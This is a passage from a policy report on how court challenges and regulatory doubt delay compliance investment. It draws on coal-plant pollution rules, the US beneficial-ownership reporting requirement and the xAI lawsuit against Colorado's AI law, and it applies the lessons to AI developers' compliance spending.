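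Several states and companies sued. Most of their claims challenged the whole rule, which created doubt in every state it covered. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the covered area, also argued that their plants did too little harm to other states' air to belong in the programme. Plants in those three states therefore had an extra reason to think they might be exempted. In December 2008 a federal appeals court released Minnesota from the programme but kept Florida and Texas in it.

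Dorsey compared 81 coal units in the three states with 880 in the other covered states, and used 200 units outside the programme as a further check. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If units in Ohio cut their emission rates after 2005 and similar units in Texas cut theirs by less, Dorsey attributes the difference to the extra doubt in Texas. This assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Doubt about the whole rule affected both groups, so the comparison measures only the effect of the additional doubt created by the three states' own claim.

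According to Dorsey's April 2017 draft, units in the three states that had no scrubber in 2004 were about 12 percentage points less likely to have installed one by 2009 than similar units in the other covered states. The analysis includes only 54 such units in the three states, so the difference amounts to six or seven scrubbers, with a margin of error from about one to about twelve.

Pollution followed the same pattern. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants with a lower chance of being regulated reduced pollution by 13% less on average. In the draft, their reductions were statistically indistinguishable from those of plants the rule had never covered. The rule had little or no detectable effect in the three states while the claim was pending, although the claim later failed in two of them.

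Plants in the three states were cleaner to begin with. About 40% of their units already had scrubbers in 2004, against 15% in the other covered states, and their average emission rate was half as high. With less pollution to remove, they might have done less anyway. Dorsey therefore matched each unit with units elsewhere in the programme that were similar in age, emission rate, type of regulation and distance from the main source of low-sulphur coal. The gap in emissions shrank somewhat but remained. It was larger among companies that ran plants both in the three states and elsewhere, so the attitudes of local executives probably do not explain it. Plants in the three states also had not lagged when an earlier programme tightened in 2000.

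Three states is still a very small sample, and some other difference between them and their neighbours could explain part of the result. Dorsey also ran the comparison using only states with Republican governors and appointed utility regulators, since all three states had both. The gap stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because this test used only a quarter of the data.

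The evidence is weakest on whether plants turned to cheap substitutes. Plants in the three states bought coal with less sulphur after 2005 and went back to higher-sulphur coal after the ruling, as the theory of waiting predicts. But this result is only marginally significant in two versions of the analysis and is not significant in the most demanding one.

After the ruling, Florida and Texas caught up. Scrubbers usually take one to two years to install, and in 2010 units in those two states were more likely to add one than units elsewhere in the programme. None of Minnesota's nine remaining units without scrubbers added one in 2010 or 2011. Nine units are too few to prove much on their own, but the result is consistent with owners having waited for the court. The catch-up in Florida and Texas is the main reason to think the earlier gap was a delay rather than a permanent refusal to invest.

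Dorsey's estimate of the cost of this delay fell with each version, from $386 million in January 2017 to $252 million in April and $124 million in the published version. In the April calculation, plants in Florida and Texas had spent $333 million on permits they could have avoided by installing scrubbers sooner, while plants in Minnesota had saved $81 million by not buying scrubbers they turned out not to need. The net cost therefore depends heavily on how the court ruled. If the court had released all three states, waiting would have saved money in all of them.

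Within Texas, the shortfall in emission cuts was about three times as large at plants that sold electricity at market prices as at plants whose prices a state regulator set. A regulator may let a utility recover the cost of a scrubber from its customers and earn a return on it, so the utility risks little by building early. AI developers have no regulator to let them recover costs this way, so they are more like the plants that sold at market prices, which held back most.

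Dorsey's result shows that additional doubt reduced investment, but many owners elsewhere were building despite a lawsuit against the whole rule. In July 2008 the appeals court rejected the entire rule, then decided in December to leave it in force while the EPA corrected it. The law firm Kelley Drye told clients in *D.C. Court of Appeals Rejects EPA Clean Air Interstate Rule* (2008) that the July ruling surprised both industry and environmental groups, and that many firms had already begun substantial capital investments.

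### What coal generators believed about the mercury rule

Owners could comply with the Clean Air Interstate Rule by buying permits, but the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which the EPA completed in 2012, did not allow that. A coal generator had to control its emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants or close. The original deadline was 2015, but regulators granted many extensions to 2016. Several states challenged the rule, and in 2014 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. In 2015 the Court told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

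Gowrisankaran and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) estimated how likely generator owners thought enforcement was. They inferred these beliefs by comparing the behaviour of 217 independently owned generators under the federal rule with that of 93 generators in states that had adopted their own mercury standards.

The state standards are a useful comparison because they were in little legal doubt. Legislatures passed the standards in Connecticut and Maryland. Environmental agencies in Illinois and Massachusetts wrote theirs with the owners of large coal plants, which led to fewer and weaker lawsuits. Gowrisankaran and colleagues knew of only one state standard that had faced a substantial court challenge, Pennsylvania's, which a state court overturned. They therefore assumed that generators under state standards were certain the standards would be enforced.

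The two groups acted at very different times.

| Years before enforcement | State standards: installed controls | State standards: closed | Federal rule: installed controls | Federal rule: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 5 | 14 | 69 |

Under the federal rule, nine of the 14 generators that installed controls did so in the final year, compared with four of 30 under the state standards. The counts alone do not show that legal doubt caused the difference, because most of the state deadlines fell earlier, when natural gas was more expensive and coal plants made more money. Some of the state standards were also less strict.

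The researchers therefore modelled each owner's yearly choice to install controls, close or carry on as before. They estimated profits from hourly electricity prices and operating costs, and allowed the controls to cost more under the federal rule. They attributed any remaining delay under that rule to doubt about enforcement. This measures owners' beliefs indirectly, and it could count delay from some other cause as legal doubt.

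By this method, owners saw enforcement as certain in 2012. The perceived chance of enforcement fell to 74% in 2013 and 42.8% in 2014, then rose to nearly 100% in 2015. The general pattern is more reliable than any single number. The 2014 estimate has a standard error of 18 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 78%. The researchers advise caution about the 2012 figure because owners under state standards may have had doubts of their own in the first year.

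The model's cost estimates may be too high. They imply that complying with the federal rule cost $883 million per generator, about fifty times the average generator's yearly profit. The total for these generators is $11.8 billion, close to the EPA's forecast of $9.6 billion. But *How EPA's power plant rule dodged industry 'fear-spreading'* (Reilly, 2021) reports that actual compliance costs were almost certainly far below that forecast. If controls were cheaper than the model assumes, owners must have had even stronger doubts that the rule would be enforced to justify the delay. Consistent with this, when the researchers assumed that controls cost the same under both kinds of rule, the estimated cost of the federal rule fell to about $695 million per generator, and the perceived chance of enforcement in 2014 fell to 30%.

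### Why an earlier decision would have raised profits and pollution

Gowrisankaran and colleagues used the model to ask what would have happened if generators had learned in 2012, instead of 2016, whether the government would enforce the rule. In both versions, they set the chance of enforcement at 79%, the average of their four yearly estimates.

Knowing earlier would have raised the generators' profits by $1.39 billion. About half of the gain would have come from lower spending on controls and half from lower closure costs, because owners could have avoided preparing for a rule that would never apply. But sulphur dioxide emissions would have risen by about 53 million pounds over 30 years, causing between $652 million and $1.776 billion in damage. The researchers counted sulphur dioxide because cutting it accounted for most of the rule's estimated benefits.

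An early decision raises pollution in the model because cheap natural gas had left many coal generators barely worth running. Like the less profitable generator in the earlier example, these would tend to close while the rule's fate was uncertain, but an early ruling against the rule would keep them open and polluting for years. Fewer generators were profitable enough in those years to respond in the opposite way, so on average about 131 generators were still running in 2016 with an early decision and 127 without one.

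In this case, doubt therefore reduced pollution mostly by leading plants to close. It also led slightly more generators to install controls, an average of 13.8 compared with 13.0 under an early decision. Some owners installed them to insure against the rule, even though it might not survive. If coal plants had been more profitable, doubt would have kept more of them open, and an early decision would have reduced pollution.

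An AI law could have a similar effect on a product that is barely worth its cost. An employer might drop a hiring tool because testing it would cost more than the tool was worth, even though a court might later strike down the law that required the tests. If a court ruled against the law early enough, the employer would keep using the tool without testing it. A leading developer is less likely to drop its main model, because it would have much more reason to keep selling it.

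### States with a record of reversal

Investors may also doubt a law because the same state has abandoned an earlier one. Fabrizio (2013) studied this in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, using state laws that require electricity suppliers to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources.

Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity markets, and eight of them later repealed those laws. In slides titled *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Fabrizio (2011) used a repeal as a sign that investors would also doubt the state's renewable-energy mandate. In states without a repeal, companies added about 28 megawatts of renewable capacity per year before the mandate and 204 per year afterwards. In states with a repeal, annual additions rose from about 45 to 108 megawatts. After adjusting for differences such as electricity prices,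 population and existing supply, Fabrizio found no statistically detectable effect of the mandates in states with a repeal.

Investors seem to have considered a state's record of keeping its commitments when new plants would help meet that state's own target, but not when the plants responded to unmet demand across the wider region. This fits the argument that firms keep investing in work that several laws require. A wind farm that can sell power in four states is less exposed if one of them reverses its policy.

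The evidence covers only eight repeals, and a state that repeals one electricity law may discourage investors in other ways too. Fabrizio checked whether earlier trends or differences between the mandates explained the result, and found that neither did. The evidence also concerns the reputation left by an earlier reversal, not a lawsuit against the mandate itself, so for AI it is most relevant to a state that has already postponed or rewritten an AI law and then asks firms to prepare for the next version.

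Broader studies mostly find that uncertainty about environmental policy reduces investment. Palikhe, Schaur and Sims (2024), in *Environmental Policy Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty using newspaper articles and found that when it rose, firms in industries sensitive to environmental policy invested less. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found larger falls in investment and research spending at firms more exposed to climate change. But more recent work by Sims, summarized in Penn State's account of a talk, *Policy Uncertainty and Electric Utility Investment*, found that American utilities invested more when policy activity became more volatile. The effect depended on whether the policies offered rewards, such as subsidies, or imposed costs, such as a carbon tax. All three findings concern investment in general. A utility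 that postpones a new power station may not postpone its pollution controls, so these studies are weaker evidence about compliance than the two on coal plants.

### Which AI investments resemble a scrubber?

The direction of these results probably carries over to AI better than their size, because power plant owners have unusually strong reasons to delay buying a scrubber. At the $319 per kilowatt Dorsey assumed, a scrubber for a 500-megawatt unit would cost about $160 million, and it can only be used to clean exhaust gases. Fabrizio expects regulatory doubt to deter investment most when the investment is specific to one policy, lasts a long time and is expensive to move, and a scrubber meets all three conditions.

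But even a scrubber can help a plant comply with more than one law. The owner of the Monroe plant in Michigan began installing scrubbers and other controls after federal and state regulators issued new rules in the mid-2000s, and all four units had them by 2014. Reilly reported that those controls also met the mercury rule, so the plant needed nothing more. The lawsuit over that rule gave the owner no reason to delay work that other rules had already prompted.

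AI compliance spending varies in the same way.

| Investment | Tied to one law? | Slow or costly to build? | Resemblance to a scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consent, notice or appeals system built into a product for one state | Mostly | Often | Strong |
| Secure access to a model's internals for outside auditors | Only if no other law or customer wants audits | Yes | Fairly strong |
| Computing set-up and software for dangerous-capability tests | Usually not | Yes | Partial |
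| Evaluation and incident-response staff | No | Slow to hire, but the firm pays them month by month | Weak |
| Policies and legal analysis for one statute | Yes | No | Weak |

The closest parallel to the power-plant case is a system that a firm has to build deep into its product to meet one state's specification. For example, a lender might have to redesign its software so that rejected applicants in one state can see the data behind the decision, correct errors and ask a person to review the result. The lender could not sell that work to anyone else and might have little use for it in other states. If a court seemed likely to strike down the law, the power-plant evidence suggests that many lenders would delay the redesign.

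The case for delaying test infrastructure is less clear. Like a scrubber, it is slow and expensive to build, but a developer can reuse it for other laws and for its own research. A firm usually loses little by putting off legal analysis of a single statute, because it can do that work quickly once the court has ruled.

The length of notice also matters. The EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule more than four years before its sulphur dioxide programme began, and completed the mercury rule three years before its first deadline. Owners could wait for much of that time and still install controls by the deadline or soon after. A plant that was late under the interstate rule could buy permits to cover its extra emissions. AI laws often give firms much less notice, and developers cannot buy permits in place of safety tests. A firm that waits may therefore miss the deadline if the law survives.

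The model also implies that the mercury rule cost an average generator fifty years of profit, and few AI safety duties would cost a leading developer anything close to that. A large developer may therefore keep a testing programme going during a lawsuit because stopping would save too little to justify the disruption. A start-up with little revenue is more like the coal generators, and the cost of a required audit could decide whether it stays in the market.

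Dorsey's power plant study would be very hard to repeat with frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and they mostly face the same laws. There are more employers that use hiring software, so a researcher could compare those in a state whose law was in court with similar employers elsewhere, but the firms would need to disclose what they had spent and tested. Coal plants have to report their emissions continuously, but there is no comparable measure of how safe an AI system is. Even a well-designed study might therefore detect a fall in spending without being able to tell whether anyone was worse off.

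The power-plant evidence is least helpful on staffing, because it shows when owners start to invest but not whether they would stop. Once an owner has paid for a scrubber, running it costs little, so switching it off saves little. An AI developer has to keep paying its evaluators and test each new model. It therefore has less reason than a coal plant's owner to delay starting, because it can stop paying if the law is overturned. But it also has more reason to cut the work when a court suspends the requirement.

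## What happens to firms that comply early? The beneficial-ownership rule

Owners of Minnesota's coal plants benefited from waiting, because a court released the state from the air-pollution programme before they had paid for scrubbers. By contrast, millions of American companies had told the Treasury who owned them, as a federal law required, by early December 2024, when a judge in Texas blocked the law. The law later did well in higher courts, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would delete their filings.

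Most of these companies lost very little money. The case is still useful because the duty switched off or on five times in three months, and officials published running counts of the reports received.

### Who had to report, and at what cost

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, overriding a veto by President Trump, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* recounts. Until then, people could usually form a company without disclosing who owned it, and criminals used anonymous shell companies to launder money. The Act required companies to name their beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it.

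The duty covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing a document with a state office, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. The Act exempted 23 types of organisation, including banks and insurers. For each owner, a company had to supply a name, date of birth, address and identity-document number, with an image of the document, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). Companies filed the reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that fights money laundering, which kept them in a confidential database. They also had to file an update whenever their ownership information changed.

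FinCEN published the rule in September 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2024. Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later were to have 30. According to BCLP's *New federal anti-crime rule requires millions of businesses to report true ownership*, wilful failure to report carried a penalty of $500 a day, before adjustment for inflation. It could also bring a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, although FinCEN said it would not pursue people who made honest mistakes.

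FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to file in the first year and almost 5 million in each later year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FinCEN provides time estimates compiling beneficial ownership details*. In its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Rule Fact Sheet*, the agency estimated that an initial report would cost most companies about $85. It estimated the labour cost of all initial reports in the first year at $21.7 billion, or about $670 per company, so it must have expected firms with complicated ownership to pay far more than $85.

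### Five switches in three months

| Date | Event | Did most American companies have to file? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A judge in Alabama rules the Act unconstitutional | Yes, except those that had sued |
| 3 December 2024 | A judge in Texas blocks the Act and the rule nationwide | No |
| 23 December 2024 | A Fifth Circuit panel suspends the injunction | Yes |
| 26 December 2024 | Other Fifth Circuit judges restore it | No |
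| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas judge suspends the rule | No |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court stays the first injunction | No, because the second order still applies |
| 18 February 2025 | The second judge stays that order | Yes, by 21 March |
| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury says it will not penalise American companies | Only on paper |
| 26 March 2025 | An interim rule exempts them | No |
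| 16 December 2025 | The Eleventh Circuit holds the Act constitutional | No |
| 14 August 2026 | A final rule confirms the exemption | No |
| 5 October 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear two challenges to the Act | No |
| 27 October 2026 | Twenty states and the District of Columbia sue to restore the duty | No |

The Alabama judge reasoned that filing incorporation papers is not a commercial activity that Congress can regulate. The order protected only the plaintiffs, a business owner and a small-business association, so everyone else still had to file.

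The Texas injunction applied to all companies and came as the largest group of them was approaching its deadline. On 23 December, a panel that thought the Act probably valid suspended the injunction, and FinCEN moved the year-end deadline back by 13 days. *Whiplash* (Casady, 2024) reports that on 26 December, judges whom the court did not identify reinstated the injunction "to preserve the constitutional status quo" until another panel could hear the appeal. They did not say that the first panel had misjudged the Act. Companies that had rushed to gather their owners' documents after the first panel's ruling no longer had to file while the injunction remained in force.

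The Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama ruling after 21 months. It held that the Act in effect bans anonymous corporate dealings, and that Congress could reasonably think such dealings, taken together, affect interstate commerce. It also rejected the argument that the reports were an unreasonable search, because they required no more detail than the currency reports the Supreme Court had allowed the government to demand from banks in the 1970s.

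By then FinCEN had already exempted every company formed in the United States. In August 2026 the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Act was constitutional, but that the exemptions made the question much less important and might have made the case moot (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*). More than 90 trade associations had asked the government to support Supreme Court review anyway, according to the S Corporation Association's *Main Street Supports SCOTUS Review of CTA* (2026). The small-business association that had won in Alabama said it still wanted a ruling because a future administration could otherwise revive the reporting duty, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The justices turned down both cases on the first day of their new term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency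 Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

### What the judges did and what the Treasury did

Court orders suspended the reporting duty nationwide for a total of about ten and a half weeks. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American companies, and that decision still stood almost 20 months later, when the states sued.

In its interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the Treasury attributed the revision to a change of administration, an executive order on deregulation and the burden on small businesses, not to the lawsuits. It went further in the final rule, admitting that its original approach was "inadequately appreciative of business burden," as quoted in Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule*.

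The Treasury could act so quickly because Congress had given it the power to make exemptions. With the written agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Treasury Secretary may exempt any class of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful against financial crime. The Treasury used this power to exempt almost every company, although an obvious use would have been to add one exemption similar in size to the 23 Congress had already listed. Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025) reported that a little under 12,000 companies a year would still have to comply.

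The courts probably did affect the timing. Without the injunctions, the main deadline would have passed 19 days before President Trump took office, and more companies would have filed by then. The new administration could still have cancelled the duty to report changes and deleted the database, but the withdrawal would have been worth less to business because many companies would already have filed. There is no sign that the injunctions caused the withdrawal.

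Anyone watching only the litigation would have missed this. In January 2025, CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) raised the possibility that the new president would tell the Justice Department to stop defending the Act, but noted that an expert thought it unlikely. The expert was right, and the department was still defending the Act in August 2026, ten days after the Treasury announced the permanent exemption.

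### Who had filed, and who was waiting

| Date | Reports filed | Share of the 32.6 million companies expected |
|---|---|---|
| Just past mid-2024 | 2.7 million | 8% |
| Early November 2024 | 6.5 million | 20% |
| Early December 2024 | Just under 10 million | 30% |
| 16 January 2025 | 14.5 million | 44% |
| 31 December 2025 | More than 16 million | 49% |

These figures count reports, some of which may be updates or corrections, so the number of companies could be a little lower. The first three figures come from Journal of Accountancy's *BOI reporting requirements*, The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* and CNBC, which got its data from the office of a congressman who wanted to repeal the Act.

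The low filing numbers are weak evidence that companies were waiting for the courts. About 70% of the expected companies had not filed by early December, after eleven months in which the duty applied to nearly all of them and no nationwide order blocked it. FinCEN was then receiving about a million reports a week. At that rate, about four million more would have arrived by 1 January, leaving nearly 19 million companies in default. There would surely have been a last-minute rush, as there is with tax returns, but it would have had to be enormous to close that gap.

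Some owners who had not filed were waiting to see how judges would rule, others had put off a dull task, and many had probably never heard of the requirement. In July, members of Congress from both parties had doubted whether the Treasury was reaching enough owners. FinCEN counted reports but did not ask owners why they had not filed, so the size of each group is unknown. The number of companies that owed a report was also uncertain. DLA Piper's *‘Tis the season and past time for a ho-ho-hum approach* (2024) attributed to FinCEN an estimate that 25 to 30 million businesses still had to file at the start of December, which is higher than the 23 million the other figures imply.

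Some of the companies that had filed had not chosen to comply early. According to The Tax Adviser, many of the reports received by November came from new businesses, which had only 90 days to file. Older companies could wait until the end of the year, so the share of them that had filed must have been lower than the table suggests.

The filings in the weeks after the injunction are better evidence of how firms react to a court order. FinCEN received nearly 4.5 million reports between 3 December and 16 January. The duty was back in force for three days before the new year, and some companies would have filed then because they thought they had to, so CFO Brew was not quite right to call these filings voluntary. But about 800,000 of the reports arrived between 2 and 16 January, when no domestic company had to file, or roughly 400,000 a week. That was about the same pace as in the summer and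 autumn.

Companies kept filing after the injunction. Reports came in at around 850,000 a week in December, slightly below the pace at the start of the month. The injunction seems to have prevented the rush that the deadline would otherwise have caused.

Sean Flynn, a co-founder of SingleFile, which sells filing software, told CFO Brew that many of his clients went ahead and filed because they had spent months working out who controlled each of their entities and did not want to learn the subject again. He summed up their view as "Let's just file it." Other clients had their reports ready but held them back, hoping the courts would strike down the Act. Flynn's clients had already paid for help, so they are a poor guide to the millions of companies that had not started. Still, the clients who filed acted like the employers who went through with pay rises after a judge blocked the overtime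 rule, which again suggests that firms tend to finish what they have started.

Filing almost stopped after that. Only about 1.5 million more reports arrived between mid-January and the end of 2025, even though the duty to file returned on 18 February with a deadline of 21 March. When FinCEN announced that deadline, it said it would consider changing it again, so companies that read the notice had good reason to wait another month. On 2 March, the Treasury said it would not penalise American companies at all.

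### The early filer and the company that waited

Suppose two small American companies each have one owner. The first files its beneficial-ownership report in November 2024, which costs $85 in staff time, and the second ignores the rule. By the end of March 2025, neither has any duty to report, so the first has spent $85 that the second saved. The first also has its owner's personal details in a government database, and it had to learn the rule from guidance that kept changing. FinCEN updated its list of frequently asked questions 15 times, and the list eventually had more than 120 entries.

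The difference could be much larger for a group of companies. At FinCEN's average of $670 per report, a group with forty entities would have spent about $27,000. Thomas Niederkofler, a partner in a property investment firm, told CFO Brew that he had filed the last of the firm's dozens of reports around November. "I kind of wish I had known earlier that there were challenges," he said. He did not object to the government tracking owners, but found it hard to decide who had "substantial control" of a complicated entity.

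The threshold formula from earlier shows why waiting was such a good bet for a simple company. The report has no residual value, and filing late costs the same $85 as filing early, apart from any penalty. The company should therefore file now only if it puts the chance that the duty will survive at

85 / (85 + L)

or more, where L is the penalty it expects to pay for being late. Suppose it would be 30 days late, the penalty is $591 a day, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone would pursue it. L is then about $177, and it should file if the duty has at least a 32% chance. If it is sure that FinCEN will give it more time whenever the duty returns, L is zero. The threshold is then 100%, and it should wait however strong the law looks.

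FinCEN extended the deadline both times, by 13 days in December and about a month in February. It had little choice, and the extensions were fair to companies that had relied on a court order. They also gave the same relief to companies that had never intended to meet the original deadline as to those that were about to file when the judge intervened.

Extensions are less help to a group that needs months to work out who controls its entities. Such a group does better to complete the analysis and prepare the report without filing it, like Flynn's more cautious clients. It is then ready for a sudden deadline and keeps its owners' details private, though it has already paid most of the cost.

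Some firms that waited still had to comply. The interim rule kept the reporting duty for foreign companies registered in the United States and gave those already registered until 25 April 2025 to file. A foreign company that had concluded from the headlines that the law no longer applied had 30 days to discover its mistake and file. The rule also exempted American owners from being reported, so companies with foreign owners had more to report.

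The comparison is also unfinished. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), attorneys general led by those of Oregon and Illinois asked a federal court in October 2026 to set aside both the interim and the final rules. They say the rules exempt more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover and so repeal the Act without a vote. Nine weeks earlier, Sauer and colleagues had described the Treasury's exemption power as "broad and unchallenged".

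The states have a serious argument that the Treasury's power to make exceptions does not let it exempt the main group the Act was meant to cover. Weissinger and McClanahan (2026) predicted this challenge in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the court will have to decide for itself how far the power goes. A later administration could also restore the reporting duty without a lawsuit.

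If the duty returns, the early filers' position will depend on whether their reports still exist. The complaint says that FinCEN plans to finish deleting them by February 2027. The states want the court to halt the deletion, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether it has begun. A company whose report survives might only have to update it. One whose report is gone would presumably have to file again, while a company that waited would file only once. The plan also appears to conflict with the Act, which requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company closes, because it would delete the records of companies that are still open.

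### How much of this applies to AI laws

Waiting until the last possible moment was often sound for ownership reports, because anyone could put one together in an afternoon and officials kept extending the deadline. A firm facing a contested AI law cannot safely assume either condition. A developer cannot recruit an evaluation team in 13 days. When the Texas app-store law came back in 2026, Apple applied the rules to new accounts from the day after its announcement, without anything like the extra month FinCEN gave. In the earlier example of an AI compliance programme, where rushing cost more and some of the work could be reused, the firm should build even if it gave the law only a 50% chance of taking effect.

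The early filers also gained little from the work, because a company already knows who owns it. The analysis had some use to groups with complicated structures, since banks must still ask business customers about their owners when they open an account. A developer keeps its test tools and logs even if an AI law is overturned, so the ownership report is more like the paperwork in AI laws than the testing or logging. For that paperwork, waiting until the deadline is near looks as sensible as it did for ownership reports in 2024.

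The chance of being caught also depends on how many firms a regulator has to monitor. FinCEN had 32 million and would not have found most of those that failed to file, so a company could reasonably put its chance of a penalty near zero. There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator can check in a morning whether each has published its safety framework. Failing to publish would therefore be much riskier for a developer than failing to file was for most companies, though it is harder to check whether a developer ran its tests properly.

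AI developers are also far less likely to be unaware of the law. Much of the non-filing in 2024 was probably due to ignorance or ordinary delay, whereas a large AI company has lawyers who follow the rulings. If such a company has no compliance programme just before a deadline, it has more likely decided to wait. The ownership figures are a better guide to AI laws that cover thousands of ordinary employers, many of whom may not know that a special law applies to the software they use to sort job applications.

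The lesson that carries over best is that a law can survive in court and still lose its effect. Suppose an adviser in December 2024 had given the Act an 80% chance of surviving its legal challenges. That would have been a good forecast, but a client who filed because of it would still have filed unnecessarily. The client needed the chance that the Act would survive and that the government would keep applying it. If there was a 50% chance that the government would keep applying a surviving Act, the duty to file had only a 40% chance of lasting.

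How far this applies to an AI duty depends on who can remove it. The Commerce Department's power to raise the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would be narrower than the Treasury's power to make exemptions. A state attorney general can decline to enforce a statute, but the duty remains law. A firm has more reason to expect a duty to last if only a legislature can remove it, though a legislature may still do so.

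A second law does not always protect a firm's investment in compliance when the first is narrowed. New York's own ownership-reporting law took effect in January 2026. But the state had tied its scope to the federal Act and FinCEN's rules, and its guidance now requires reports only from limited liability companies formed abroad, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026). When the federal rule narrowed, a New York company that had gathered ownership records to satisfy both laws therefore had its duties reduced under both. Similarly, three AI laws would give a developer much less protection against a reversal than they appear to if two of them borrowed their definitions from the third.

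Nobody has measured whether the early filers will be slower to comply next time. Niederkofler's regret is a single case, and $85 is too little for most owners to resent losing. A developer that had spent $10 million on a testing programme just before the government withdrew the requirement would remember it for longer. Fabrizio found that renewable-energy mandates had no detectable effect in states with a record of repeal, which suggests that the developer's investors would remember it too.

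## What a lawsuit did to Colorado's AI law

Some of the work Colorado businesses did to prepare early for the state's 2024 AI law became unnecessary when the state replaced the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it, as SB 24-205, in May 2024, and the legislature later postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department had joined the suit. By mid-November no judge had ruled on either law's constitutionality, but the suit had led Colorado to agree not to penalise early violations.

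### What the 2024 law required

The 2024 law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. It applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and the like. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

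Deployers would have had most of the work. A bank that used AI to score loan applicants would have had to run a risk-management programme, regularly assess the system's impact, and tell applicants about the system in advance. Applicants it turned down would have been entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, heard by a person where feasible. Developers would have had to give deployers the documentation they needed for their assessments. The law would have presumed that a firm had taken reasonable care if it completed the specified steps, so part of the paperwork would have given firms a limited safe harbour.

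### xAI's claims and the federal one

xAI, which makes the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Its six claims rest on four parts of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

- **Free speech.** xAI treats building a model as a form of expression. It says the law would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.
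- **Interstate commerce.** Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarises this claim as an objection to Colorado regulating companies outside its borders and burdening trade between states.
- **Due process.** xAI says key provisions are too vague for a company to know what they require.
- **Equal protection.** The law exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI says this wrote discrimination into the statute.

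The Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. According to the National Law Review, this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December 2025 executive order. The Justice Department objected to the law's diversity exemption and its duty to prevent unintentional disparities. It argued in its complaint that the law would cause discrimination, because a deployer that found a disparity in its results would feel pressure to adjust the system by race or sex.

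Colorado has not answered any of these arguments in court. Its answer was due on 12 June, but by then the parties had agreed to suspend the case. The free-speech claim seems to fit a chatbot's answers better than a bank's loan scores, and the law was mainly about systems like the bank's.

### The order of 27 April

Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for the pause, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it in a *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). The attorney general may not start any investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that motion within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

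Chung used a test for pausing a case that covers matters such as cost and the court's time, and he did not consider whether xAI was likely to win. The order therefore gave firms no reason to lower their estimate of the law's chances in court. Chung also found that a pause "does not negatively impact nonparties." This is debatable, because the job applicants and borrowers the law was meant to protect were not parties, but none of the parties had a reason to raise the point.

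The order's wording is not limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also described it as a pause of the law itself. After *Trump v. CASA*, a contested injunction would probably have protected only xAI, so Colorado seems to have agreed to more than a judge would have imposed. But a firm outside the case would have little say if the parties later agreed to narrow the order.

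The order also covers "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session," which describes SB 26-189. It is less clear whether the order covers the Chatbot Safety Act, which matters to xAI because Grok is a chatbot. The legislature passed that act as a separate law in the same month and added it to the same part of the state code.

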